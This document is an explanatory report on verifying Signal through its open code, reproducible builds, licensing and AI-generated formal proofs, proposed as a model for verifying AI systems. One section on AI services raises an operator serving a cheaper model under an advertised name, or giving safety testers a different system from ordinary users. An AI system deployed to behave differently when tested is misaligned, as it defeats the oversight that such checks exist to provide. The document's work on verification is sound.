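# Signal's open code as a model for verifying frontier AI systems, and where openness falls short of verification

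## What does Signal publish, and what is there to verify?

Signal is a free app for private messages, voice calls and video calls on phones and desktop computers. It had about 70 million monthly users in January 2025. The company behind it, Signal Messenger LLC, belongs to the nonprofit Signal Technology Foundation. The programmer Moxie Marlinspike and the WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton started the foundation in 2018. Acton is now chief executive, and Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher and well-known critic of big technology companies, is president.

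Signal publishes nearly all of its code. The companies with the strongest AI models mostly sell access to their systems while keeping the inner workings private. Could Signal's openness serve as a model for verifying those systems? Verification here means checking a claim about a system using evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes the claim.

Signal's central promise is end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's device, which holds the secret key, can unscramble it. Signal's server passes the scrambled message along but cannot read it. A 2016 subpoena for user data from a federal grand jury in Virginia tested this promise. *Looking back at how Signal works, as the world moves forward* (moxie0, 2020), which Marlinspike wrote under his Signal blog name, reports that the government received only two dates: when the user had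 opened the account and when the user had last connected. This is better evidence than a privacy policy because lying to a grand jury is a crime, but it covers only one account in one year.

Encryption protects a message only in transit. Software on the recipient's laptop can read whatever the recipient reads, and Whittaker has called AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*). The sender also needs the right key. To encrypt a message for a friend, a phone fetches the friend's public key from Signal's server, and a dishonest server could supply its own key instead. Two users can rule that out by comparing a code in person. Signal now has an automatic check too, for which two outside firms, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, audit a log of keys (Constantin, 2026, *Automatic key verification*).

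### The public code

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as Java that a trained person can read and change. A program called a compiler translates this text into a binary, a file that a phone can run but that people can understand only with a lot of effort. Anyone who installs Signal from an app store receives a binary.

Signal publishes its source code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Its page there listed 116 repositories, or code collections, in December 2024. Three hold the apps for Android, iOS (the iPhone's operating system) and desktop computers. A fourth holds the server, and a fifth, libsignal, holds the cryptography, including the protocol that encrypts the messages. But Signal keeps the server's spam filter private to avoid helping abusers, and the standard Android app normally relies on Google Play Services, which is closed code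 from Google.

Programmers check whether two files are the same by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. So two people can find out whether they have the same 100-megabyte app by comparing 64 characters over the phone.

To create a digital signature, a developer combines a file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Phones use signatures to reject updates from impostors. But a signature establishes only where a file came from, so a company can validly sign a binary that behaves differently from its published source.

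### What the licence requires

Signal releases its apps and server under the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL. The foundation campaigns for people's freedom to study and change the software they use. The AGPL is a "copyleft" licence, which lets anyone use, copy and alter the code but requires whoever passes on an altered version to pass on its source too, under the same terms.

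The foundation's older licence, the GPL, requires people to share a program's source only when they hand over a copy of the program. It therefore doesn't cover a company that runs an altered program on its own server for the public to use over the internet. Topham (2021), in *The fundamentals of the AGPLv3*, traces the fix to Affero, a firm that ran web forums and email and wanted anyone who built on its code to share their code too. Affero published the first version of the licence in 2002, with the foundation's help.

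Section 13 of the license now contains the fix: "if you modify the Program, your modified version must prominently offer all users" who interact with it over a network a free download of the corresponding source. The corresponding source includes everything needed to generate, install and run the program, including the build scripts, but not general-purpose tools such as the compiler. If a rival started a messenger on an altered copy of Signal's server, the rival's users could demand the altered code.

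The clause's duty to offer source code applies only to those who modify the program, as Mitchell (2021) points out in *Reading AGPL*, a beginner's guide to the licence. An operator who runs an unaltered copy need not offer anyone the source, unless the program already does so by itself. Mitchell also describes a case the drafters seem not to have planned for. If one person modifies the program and gives the source to another, who runs it as a public service, the second person can argue, with support from the wording, that they modified nothing and so don't owe their users the source.

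Even when an operator fully complies, the Affero GPL gives users only a right to receive the source code, not a way to compare it with the program running on the server. The GNU Project acknowledges in *Why the Affero GPL*, its explanation of the licence, that having the source does not give users control over the computing on the server or tell them what other software there may be examining or changing their data. If an operator fails to offer the source, the project's remedy is to have a lawyer complain. The lawyer would first need some evidence that the running code differs from the published code, which users do not have.

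A licence is a copyright owner's permission to other people, and the owner needs no such permission. Copyleft licences do not limit what authors do with their own software, as Meeker (2023) notes in *AGPL in the light of day*. So for any code that Signal wholly owns, section 13 does not oblige it to offer its users anything.

Outside contributions complicate this, because a volunteer who writes part of a program owns that part and may license it to the company under the AGPL alone. Many companies therefore ask contributors to sign an agreement that grants wider rights. Kühn, who helped create the Affero licence, objects to the resulting imbalance in *Toward Copyleft Equality for All* (2020). His example is the database company MongoDB, which wrote a stricter licence for everyone else while its contributor agreement left MongoDB itself free of the terms. A contributor guide for Signal's iOS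 app also directs volunteers to an agreement, with the stated reason that Apple requires them to relicense their code. How much of the server code Signal owns is a separate question, but it publishes whatever it owns outright by choice and can stop, as it did for almost a year from April 2020, according to Lin's *Signal Just Made One Years Worth Of Server-Side Source Code Available* (2021).

### Four claims

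People who trust Signal "because the code is public" are relying on four claims at once:

1. The published thing has the promised property.
2. The developer made the shipped thing from the published thing.
3. The running thing is the shipped one.
4. Everyone gets the same one.

Suppose a school promises soup without nuts and pins the recipe to the canteen door. A central kitchen cooks the soup and delivers it in tubs. The parent of an allergic child still has reasons to worry. The recipe might include a stock cube that contains nuts, or the kitchen might not have followed the recipe. Somebody at the counter might have stretched the soup with leftover satay sauce. Even if the main pot is safe, this child's bowl might come from a different one.

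Reading the recipe, even expertly, helps the parent only with the stock cube, and watching the cooks helps only with the kitchen. A laboratory test of one bowl is good evidence about that bowl but leaves the parent unsure about the next one.

Signal publishes its source code and promises that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Expert review of the code can help check that promise, but what Signal ships is the binary in the app store. Since 2016, Signal has given instructions for rebuilding its Android app from source and comparing the result with Google's copy. *Reproducible Signal builds for Android* (moxie0, 2016) announced this process.

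Signal runs one program on the user's phone and another on machines it rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A determined user can get at the file on the phone but not the program on the rented machines. Whether everyone gets the same version matters most to a person a government has singled out. If a doctored app were sent only to one journalist's phone, everyone who tested a public copy would still find nothing wrong.

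A failure at any of these points can make the other evidence useless to the person affected. For example, even a thorough review of the code does not help a user whose phone is running different code. The following sections therefore explain which of the four claims each kind of check supports.

### The same claims about an AI service

The model behind a chatbot is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, a program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. The program works through huge amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

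Users rarely interact with the model alone. The company starts each conversation with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. It also adds filters that block some requests and answers, tools such as web search, and software that routes each request to one of several models. The deployed AI system includes all of these components, so two systems with identical weights can behave quite differently.

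The developer and operator of an AI service make the same four claims as Signal, about different objects. The first is that what they publish has a promised property. The published thing might be a set of weights or, for a closed service, only a description of the model with some test results, and the property might be that the system refuses to help build a weapon. Second, the developer claims to have made the released model from the data and by the methods it describes. Third, the operator claims that the system answering today is the advertised one, with no cheaper model in its place and no unannounced change to the system prompt. Fourth, the operator claims that everybody gets that system, both ordinary customers and the safety tester whose account the company could easily recognise.

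An important difference between Signal and an AI model is that it's less clear what counts as the model's source code. The AGPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications to it. That form is clear for a messaging app, but for a model it could be the weights, or the data and code that produced them. People disagree about how much a developer must release before a model counts as open source.

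### What openness might be worth

Openness is meant to give users a better reason for trust than a company's promises. moxie0 wrote in 2020 that thirty years of companies "responsibly" managing people's data had brought one breach after another, and that Signal had instead opened its code "to help build that trust" in its engineering. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, also cites the open code as a reason to trust Signal, along with its encryption, how little data it stores and its nonprofit owner.

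The same reasoning applies to AI. Readers can't tell from a company's assurance alone whether its model is safe. If outsiders can examine the system, a false assurance becomes risky for the developer, who then has a reason to be careful even with releases that nobody examines.

Sceptics reply that publishing something does not mean anyone has checked it, and that the public tends to assume "open source" means somebody has. Some evidence supports them. When moxie0 wrote in June 2020 that all of Signal's software was open source, the public server code was already six weeks out of date. Users may also make mistakes in the checks they can perform themselves. In a study the Internet Society published in 2016, 21 of 28 participants failed to compare Signal's key codes correctly, and most of those 21 believed they had succeeded.

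This is a reason to be careful about crediting companies for openness. An AI company could publish one set of weights, earn a reputation for openness with it, and serve a different model under the same name. This is not an argument for secrecy, since users of a fully closed messenger would have had even less to check.

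## How does a reproducible build tie the app to its source code?

A security expert who has read Signal's published code and found nothing wrong still has to show that Signal built the app on the phone from that code. The easiest way is to build the app from the public source and check whether the resulting file is identical to the one on the phone.

Outsiders can check the official app by building their own copy from the published source, but only if the build is reproducible. *Reproducible Builds*, the VPN company Mullvad's notes on its Android app, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. If an outsider's copy matches the official one, either the developer used the published source or something that both builds share altered them in the same way.

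Attackers have already used the gap between published and shipped code. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan spent three years getting a backdoor into xz, a compression library that many Linux systems rely on. Andres Freund, an engineer, found it in March 2024 while looking into a minor slowdown. Part of the malicious code was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed that part. Julien Malka of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris has since examined how reproducible builds could have helped detect the attack, according to a summary by Reproducible Builds (2025), a project that promotes the technique.

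### Why two builds of the same code differ

Two people who compile the same source code will often get different files, even if both are honest. Build tools often write the current time into their output. They may also record where the source was stored on disk, including each person's folder names. The order of files can differ too, because one computer lists a folder alphabetically and another by date. Tools also vary between machines. F-Droid's *Reproducible Builds*, a guide from an app store for free software, warns that the same version of Google's toolkit for native code (code compiled directly for the phone's processor) gives different binaries on macOS and on Ubuntu Linux.

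Some causes of mismatched builds are harder to find. Reproducible Builds described build tools that ordered some steps according to where the computer happened to put its data in memory. Reproducible Builds (2026) also reported that one server had reproduced the search program grep and another had not. The grep build downloads translations from the internet, so its result depends on the day it runs.

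These differences are harmless, but comparing hashes can't distinguish them from a backdoor, so developers have to remove them all. They can replace every timestamp with one fixed time, sort lists before using them, and specify the exact version of each tool. The developers of curl, a widely used download program, publish the time of each release to the second so that other people can put the same time into their own copies (Reproducible Builds, 2024).

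### Checking the Android app

An Android app comes as an APK, which is a zip archive of compiled code, images, texts and settings. Signal's instructions for checking it have changed several times since 2016, and the current ones come with Signal's *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences*, a change to the app's public repository. The check has four steps:

1. The user looks up which version of Signal is on the phone, downloads the source code and switches to the release tag for that version. A tag is a label that marks the exact state of the code at a release.
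2. The user builds the app inside Docker, a program that runs software in a sealed-off environment. Signal publishes the recipe for this environment, which fixes the operating system and the build tools. The recipe can change from one version to the next, so the user has to set up the environment afresh each time.
3. The user connects the phone to the computer and copies the installed app with adb, Google's tool for controlling Android devices from a computer.
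4. The user compares the two apps with apkdiff, a script that Signal supplies.

On a typical phone, the installed app consists of a base APK, one APK for the phone's processor type and one for its screen's pixel density. Another Google tool, bundletool, produces the corresponding APKs from the user's own build, and the user runs apkdiff on each pair. If every comparison ends with "APKs match!", the user has evidence that Signal built this app from the public code. Because the copy came from the phone and not from a website, the match is also evidence about what is installed on that phone.

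The user can't verify the app by comparing hashes because the official app contains a digital signature that the user's own build lacks. Instead, apkdiff unpacks both archives and compares the files inside, skipping the signature. It now also skips what Signal calls "extra harmless metadata added by the Play Store".

Critics object that whoever writes the list of exceptions decides what counts as a match. In 2022 some pointed out that apkdiff skipped resources.arsc as well as the signature. That file is a table in which the app looks up its texts, images and layouts. A bug in Google's tools had once made the file unpredictable, but the script still skipped it three years after Google fixed the bug in 2019. Apps can keep things like web addresses in such tables, so a change there isn't always cosmetic.

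F-Droid uses a stricter method that doesn't need a list. Its servers build an app from source and then copy the developer's signature from the official app onto the new build. Android's newer signatures cover almost the whole archive, so the copied signature is valid only if the two files are otherwise identical. If it is valid, F-Droid can publish the developer's own signed file, knowing that it matches the source. This method wouldn't work for the copy of Signal in Google's store, because Google changes the app after Signal uploads it.

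### How well the check has worked

When Signal introduced the check in 2016, it covered only part of the app. The code for voice calls came in precompiled native libraries, which the build copied in. At the time, moxie0 acknowledged that making those libraries reproducible was likely to be harder. A match showed that both apps contained the same library files, but not which source code those files came from. The same limit applies to any precompiled component that a build downloads.

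Then Google changed how it distributes apps. Developers used to upload a finished APK, but they now upload an "app bundle", from which Google's store generates the pieces each phone needs. This makes downloads smaller, but it also means there is no longer one official Signal app for everybody to compare against.

Fay Stegerman, a developer who works on reproducible Android apps, doubts that a check under these conditions means much. In *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?*, Stegerman (2024) argued that the point of a reproducible build is that many strangers can agree on one correct result, and she couldn't compare results with a friend unless their phones were nearly identical. Another developer, kpcyrd, replied that Debian, a large Linux distribution, also ships different files for different processors, and that a well-documented set of variants can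 still be reproducible. Stegerman agreed in theory but worried that checking all the pieces of an app was no longer practical, because the pieces a phone receives depend on its processor, languages, screen and Android version, and Google may add more on demand.

Both have a point. For a user who only wants to check the app on their own phone, the variants make the check longer but no less reliable. But most users depend on the idea that a few volunteers could check on everyone's behalf, and the variants undermine that much more.

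Google also acquired a key for signing Signal's updates. Before that, only Signal could sign them, so Google could refuse to distribute the app but could not replace it with an altered version that phones would accept as an update. Signal's developers have explained that they gave up sole control of signing because their old key was only 1,024 bits long, too short by modern standards, and the Play Store would let them switch to a longer one only if they joined Google's signing service.

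Android Developers' *Code transparency for app bundles* describes a partial remedy from Google. Before uploading an app, the developer lists the hashes of its compiled code files and signs the list with a separate key that Google never receives. Users can then confirm that the code on their phone matches the code the developer uploaded. But the list leaves out images, texts and the manifest, the file that declares which permissions the app requests. Phones don't check the list automatically, so users have to run a tool and compare a fingerprint with one the developer published elsewhere. The list also doesn't connect the uploaded code to the public source, so it can't replace a rebuild.

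The rebuild has sometimes failed. In May 2024 Stegerman filed a bug report with Signal because the Android builds had not been reproducible for months. She could not explain every difference, but Reproducible Builds quoted her as finding "zero evidence of any kind of compromise". In October 2025 the Signal developer Greyson Parrelli described a new cause, which was that the Play Store was adding attributes to some of the app's files about languages and resources. Signal could not skip those files without missing real changes. Parrelli was reluctant to make apkdiff distinguish the Play Store's additions from real changes, because it would complicate a very readable script, but he saw no other reasonable option.

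Signal made that change and closed issue 13565, the bug report on its GitHub page. The update added 1,736 lines across eight files, not all of them part of the script. It also removed the sentence in the instructions that called apkdiff "short and easy to examine". The change was probably Signal's best option, but a user now has more code to read before relying on the result.

### Who runs it?

Signal says in its instructions that it tests the process automatically every day, though bugs are still possible. The test should alert the developers when something breaks, but because Signal runs it on its own app, it can't reassure anyone who suspects the company. Outsiders have also worked on reproducibility. The programmer BarbossHack keeps a public GitHub page that tracks which open-source messengers are reproducible, as Reproducible Builds noted in May 2026. Georg Kofler wrote a master's thesis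 at the Johannes Kepler University of Linz on a reproducible build process for Signal and another messenger, Wire.

Debian has gone much further. Its public rebuilding service tries to reproduce the packages that Debian distributes, and since May 2026 the release team has kept new packages out of the next version if the service can't reproduce them. Holger Levsen, a developer with the Reproducible Builds project, stressed in a talk that month that it isn't enough to build a package twice in a laboratory and get the same result. That shows the build is consistent, but only a comparison with the file that users download can expose a compromised build server.

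It also helps to check early. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). Of these, 83% built, and 94% of those were still identical to the original, or about 78% overall. Most of the failures happened because a component the build needed was no longer available. An investigator who wants to check a suspicious app years after its release may therefore be unable to reproduce it.

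### Desktop computers and iPhones

Only the Linux version of Signal's desktop app has a check. The user builds the package in Docker, downloads the official one and compares their hashes. This is simpler and stricter than the Android check because there is no list of exceptions. But Signal's *Reproducible builds*, the instructions that came with a test release of version 7.30, calls the process experimental, says that it may not work on public releases yet, and gives no instructions for Windows or macOS. *Signal Desktop Reproducible*, a separate project by the outside programmer 0mniteck to rebuild version 8 for Linux, was still marked as work in progress in 2026.

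The biggest gap in verification is on the iPhone. Apple encrypts the apps in its store, even free ones with public code, using an anti-piracy system called FairPlay. To read an encrypted app, a user needs a jailbroken phone, which is one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions and some of the phone's security with them.

The rival messenger Telegram does give instructions for the iPhone in *Reproducible Builds for iOS and Android*, but they require a jailbroken phone, 90 gigabytes of disk space and at least an hour and a half to set up a virtual Mac. Even a successful comparison ends with a list of parts that the user could not check, including the Apple Watch app and the still-encrypted extensions for Siri, sharing and notifications.

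Apple offers no easier way to make this check. Quinn, an Apple support engineer, explained in the developer forum thread *Code signing to check for IOS ipa integrity* that the company re-signs apps, encrypts them and removes parts that a particular device doesn't need. Apple may make further changes over time, and Quinn said there is no supported way to distinguish them from tampering.

Signal has made broader claims about its builds than its checks support. When Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets agencies demand technical help from companies, jlund (2018) replied on Signal's blog, in *Setback in the outback*, that the company could not include a backdoor. jlund added that reproducible builds and similar comparisons make it possible to ensure that users' devices run the code that Signal distributes. That was reasonable for Android phones, but iPhone users had no practical way to check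 this.

### An altered copy for one person

The same law prompted a reply from Scarff, a sceptical programmer. *Of course state actors can add a backdoor to Signal* describes a scenario in which the police add a few lines to Signal's public code so that the app sends them the user's messages. They order Apple to deliver this version to one suspect with Signal's next update. The suspect accepts the update, and the police get the messages. Signal's developers have done nothing wrong and may never find out. The law forbids "systemic" weaknesses, but Scarff argues that the government could describe this one as targeted at a single person and therefore allowed.

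The chance that somebody notices an altered version of the app depends on how many users receive it. Suppose one user in 100,000 checks each new version, an invented figure that would mean 700 of Signal's 70 million users. If an attacker sends an altered version to *n* users without knowing who checks, the chance that a given recipient doesn't check is 0.99999, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

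| Users who receive the altered app | Chance that at least one of them checks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Reproducible builds protect even people who have never heard of them. Although hardly anyone checks their copy of the app, an attacker who alters it for a million users is almost certain to fail. But an attack on a single user will almost certainly succeed, because the 700 people who check are testing only their own copies.

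The figures are also optimistic about detection, because a real attacker could avoid programmers and other people who seem likely to check. The calculation also assumes that people who find a mismatch report it and that others take them seriously, which is less likely if the check has been failing for months for harmless reasons. On the iPhone, the share of users who check must be close to zero, so even an altered app sent to everyone might go unnoticed. Scarff writes that nobody seems to monitor the iPhone builds routinely.

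Targets can protect themselves by running the check on their own phones after every update, but few journalists or dissidents have the time. The check also assumes that the phone gives the computer a true copy of the app, which may be false if the attacker controls the phone's operating system too.

A public log of binaries would help much more. Signal would add the hash of each app release to a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not secretly change. Phones would refuse to install any version whose hash was not in the log. To get an altered app onto a target's phone, an attacker would have to log it, and everyone could then see a version that Signal never announced and that nobody could rebuild from the public source. One volunteer who rebuilt every entry could protect all users, including those who never check anything.

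The log's operator might show the target a different log from the one everybody else sees. To prevent this, independent monitors compare what they have received. The programming language Go already works in much the same way. Google runs a public database of hashes for Go software, and the programmer Andrew Ayer has set up a service that checks it for inconsistent answers and also rebuilds the official Go tools from source, as Reproducible Builds reported. Debian's developers have begun to outline their own log.

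For Signal, the main obstacle is that Google and Apple control what phones install. They would have to make phones refuse any version missing from the log, and the log would need an entry for every variant their stores generate. Google's "code transparency" involves no public log. Targets could use the developer's signature to detect code that Google had altered, but only if they knew how to check it. If a government forced Signal to sign a special version, the check wouldn't reveal it because the signature would be valid.

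### What if the compiler is dishonest?

Even a perfect match depends on things that nobody has checked. Security engineers call what a check takes for granted its trusted base. For a rebuilt app, this includes the compiler, and the programmer Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how badly trusting a compiler could go wrong.

Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, started with a compiler that recognises when it is compiling the login program and adds a secret password to it. The password lets the attacker in but doesn't appear in the login program's source code. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice the trick, so Thompson added another. Programmers usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old one, so he made the compiler recognise when it was compiling itself and insert both tricks into the result. The attacker can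 then delete both tricks from the compiler's source code, and the existing binary will still add them to each new version.

Reproducible builds don't detect this attack. Everyone who follows Signal's instructions uses the same tools, because otherwise the results wouldn't match. If the shared compiler added a backdoor, it would add the same one to Signal's official app and to every volunteer's copy, and apkdiff would report a match.

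David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling. Suppose you distrust compiler A but have its source code. You find a second compiler, B, from somebody unconnected with A, and take these steps:

1. Compile A's source code with B. The result is a new compiler. Its file will look different from A's, since B translates code in its own way, but it should behave like A because it comes from the same source.
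2. Compile A's source code again, this time with the new compiler. Two compilers that behave alike should turn the same input into the same output. So the result should be identical, bit for bit, to what you get when A compiles its own source.

If A contains Thompson's trick, it will insert the trick when it compiles itself. The new compiler won't, because B built it from clean source code, so the two files will differ. The attack can stay hidden only if B contains a trick that affects A's source in the same way. B doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, and it can be old or slow. But A must build reproducibly, or harmless differences between the files would hide the one caused by the attack.

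Some programmers try to avoid the problem by starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect. The GNU Mes project uses such a program to build a simple compiler, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, a developer on the project, has pointed out that the chain still passes through some very old software.

For most Signal users, Thompson's attack is a more remote threat than a targeted update, because an attacker would have to corrupt a compiler that thousands of other projects use and risk detection. But the attack shows that a rebuild shifts trust from Signal to the makers of the build tools. That is an improvement if, as seems likely, the toolmakers have less interest than Signal in what the app contains.

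### The app at the other end

All of these checks concern the user's own app, but a conversation involves at least two apps. In the spring of 2025, a Reuters photo showed Mike Waltz, then leaving his post as US national security adviser, reading messages under a table. The app looked like Signal, but the news site 404 Media recognised it as TM SGNL, a modified version from the Israeli company TeleMessage.

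TM SGNL, TeleMessage's version of Signal, keeps an archive of its users' messages. The journalist Micah Lee found that the company can read them as plain text, although its marketing suggested otherwise (*Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials, can access plaintext chat logs*). Someone who wrote to a TM SGNL user from the official Signal app could have rebuilt that app from its public code and found a perfect match. The encryption would also have worked as promised, but the recipient's app would still have stored a copy of the message for TeleMessage.

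Comparing key codes would not have helped either, because it confirms that a message goes to the right person's device but not which program on the device opens it.

TeleMessage published source code for its apps. The Android code came with its complete history, including the names of the people who made each change, according to Lee in *Here's the source code for the unofficial Signal app used by Trump officials*. The iPhone code seemed to be unmodified Signal, in which case it can't have been the full source of an app that archives messages. The Android code still contained an old copy of Signal's *Reproducible Builds* instructions, which have the reader download the code from Signal's own repository. A TM SGNL user who followed them exactly would have rebuilt the official Signal app rather than the one on their phone.

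A phone could in principle use remote attestation to check what software is running on the device at the other end. That device's hardware would sign a statement about the software it has loaded. But no software check can stop a person from showing the screen to someone else, or a photographer from taking a picture of it.

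## What has public review of Signal's code established?

A reproducible build copies any mistakes in the source code. If Signal's public code leaked messages, an app rebuilt from it would leak them too and would still match the official app. So it matters whether the public code does what Signal promises. People have read it for years, and since November 2026 there are also mathematical proofs about part of it.

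### From the design to the code

Cryptographers started with Signal's protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and encrypt messages. After each message, a phone computes a new key from the current one and deletes the old key. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This provides forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to decrypt yesterday's messages.

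The thief could still compute every later key, so the phones also keep agreeing on new secrets and mixing them into the keys. This locks the thief out again, a property cryptographers call post-compromise security. Signal calls the whole mechanism the Double Ratchet.

Katriel Cohn-Gordon and colleagues published the first formal analysis of this design in 2017, when WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger had already brought it to more than a billion people. They worked out the protocol from Signal's public code, defined what an attacker could do, and proved that the keys would stay secret under standard assumptions. They found no major flaws. But a proof about a design can't rule out mistakes in the program that implements it.

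In 2023 Signal introduced PQXDH, a new handshake for starting conversations. It combines a conventional way of agreeing on a key with one meant to resist future quantum computers. Researchers from the French institute Inria and the verification company Cryspen modelled it with two automated proof tools. They found no serious problem in the design but some loose wording in the specification, according to Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH*. In theory, an attacker could have passed off a conventional public key as a quantum-resistant one, or the reverse. The researchers confirmed that this attack wouldn't work against Signal's actual code, and Signal's developers worked with them to improve the specification.

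In 2025, Signal added a third, quantum-resistant ratchet called SPQR, which turned the Double Ratchet into the Triple Ratchet. This time the reviewers worked on the code as well as the design. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped Signal verify that the new code could not "panic", the Rust programming language's term for an abrupt crash. This is useful, but code can still leak secrets without crashing.

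### What AlphaProof Code proved

Google DeepMind connected the security goals to the compiled program with AlphaProof Code, an AI system that Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced on 10 November 2026 in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. The system does formal verification, which means stating a property mathematically and proving that a program has it for every possible input, whereas testing tries only some inputs.

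Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Landmark projects took many person-years each, as Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) point out in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Five people at Google completed the Signal proofs in four weeks and did not write a single line of proof by hand. They worked in four stages:

1. They compiled libsignal, Signal's cryptography library, into a small test program for 64-bit ARM processors, the type in most phones. The part they verified came to about 140,000 machine instructions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*.
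2. With the help of AI models, they wrote Signal's security goals as exact statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Human experts reviewed every statement.
3. They described in Lean what each machine instruction does.
4. AI agents wrote the proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of reasoning, accepted or rejected them.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof for ten theorems about one-to-one chats. The theorems cover handshake secrecy, authentication of the two parties, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. They hold even against an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers and has stolen some of the keys, though post-compromise security holds only if the attacker doesn't interfere at the next key update.

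The kernel checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them to rely on the result. People do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that define what the proofs are about. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net, divides these into about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and 8,000 on the behaviour of machine code.

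The trusted base also includes Lean itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a bug that undermined the language's guarantee against accepting false proofs (its soundness). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, responds to such concerns in *Why Lean?* (2026) by noting that several independent kernels can check the same proof.

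The Rust compiler, however, is not in the trusted base. The theorems are about the machine instructions it produced, so if it had broken one of the proven properties, the proof of that property would have been impossible.

### Testing the proofs

A careless specification can be so weak that even a broken program satisfies it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AlphaProof Code* by putting two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into separate copies of the code. One made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. For both copies, the system produced a proof that the program was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification is strong enough to exclude real mistakes, but the test covered only two, and the researchers knew in advance what they were.

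The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal they verified. Antipov reports that the team did find 15 gaps and errors in earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of which affected Signal's running code. Experts had missed these problems in arguments written for specialist readers.

The theorems use two models of an attacker. In the symbolic model, encryption is unbreakable without the right key, and the attacker tries to learn the contents of messages by intercepting, replaying and recombining them. In the more realistic computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can guess and calculate but has limited computing power.

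The proof that the handshake stays secret against a future quantum computer is symbolic. The computational theorems cover only attackers with conventional computers. Signal added SPQR so that a conversation could recover after an attacker with a quantum computer steals its keys, but the researchers did not prove that it does this. They proved that adding SPQR leaves the protocol no weaker than the Double Ratchet.

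### What lies outside the proofs

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) stresses that the researchers verified a small test program and not all of libsignal. They left out several things that matter to ordinary users:

| Outside the proofs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Android and iPhone apps | An app could leak a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it |
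| Group chats | A flaw could affect the separate rules for sharing keys within a group |
| Several devices per person | An attacker could link an extra device to the account |
| First contact | The user could start with an impostor's key |
| Key generation | Keys could be predictable enough to guess |
| Side channels | An attacker could work out a key from timing or power use |
| Underlying cryptography | An encryption method, or the code for it, could be broken |

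The researchers expect the results to carry over to phones if the apps run the same protocol code unchanged, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. That is plausible, but a phone runs a different binary from the one they verified. The proofs also cover version 0.105.4 of libsignal, and Signal changes its code often. Repeating the work for each release might be expensive. Google has called the method computationally demanding but has not disclosed what it cost.

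### Why outsiders could do this

None of this work required Signal to grant anyone access. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues could study the protocol through the code. The DeepMind team could compile the library themselves and restore old bugs, because a public repository keeps earlier versions. DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so a sceptic can check them in Lean without trusting Google, which has its own interest because Google Messages uses Signal's protocol.

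WhatsApp illustrates a drawback of closed code. It also uses Signal's protocol, but in its own software, which DeepMind did not verify. Antipov mentions a separate 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the version in WhatsApp Web, so WhatsApp's users can't assume that DeepMind's result applies to their app.

A second project, Signal Shot, aims to verify libsignal more openly. The Beneficial AI Foundation is funding it, and outside companies such as Runtime Verification plan to take part. Its supporters were preparing the launch in April 2026. That month, de Moura compared it to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers around the world checked a difficult mathematical proof in Lean.

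Signal Shot starts from the source code. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust program into Lean, and people and AI systems then prove properties of the translation. These proofs aren't tied to one type of processor, so they could apply to every app that uses the code. But they rely on the compiler and the translator being correct. Translation is a weak point. Klaus and colleagues report an independent analysis which found that Hax, a similar tool, changed the meaning of some Rust programs when translating them. Cryspen had used Hax to verify SPQR.

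Signal Shot is also less far along. In June 2026 the Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean*, an online model of the handshake, still marked the main security theorem as incomplete. But the foundation is working on something DeepMind took for granted. According to slides by the physicist Max Tegmark, it has a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that does some of the basic arithmetic behind Signal's keys.

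### A proof is only as good as its specification

A machine-checked proof covers every input, but only for the property that somebody wrote down. Cryptographers can define secrecy exactly, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for how an AI model should behave. Cryptographers still make mistakes, and a February 2026 dispute over a library called libcrux shows how these can go unnoticed.

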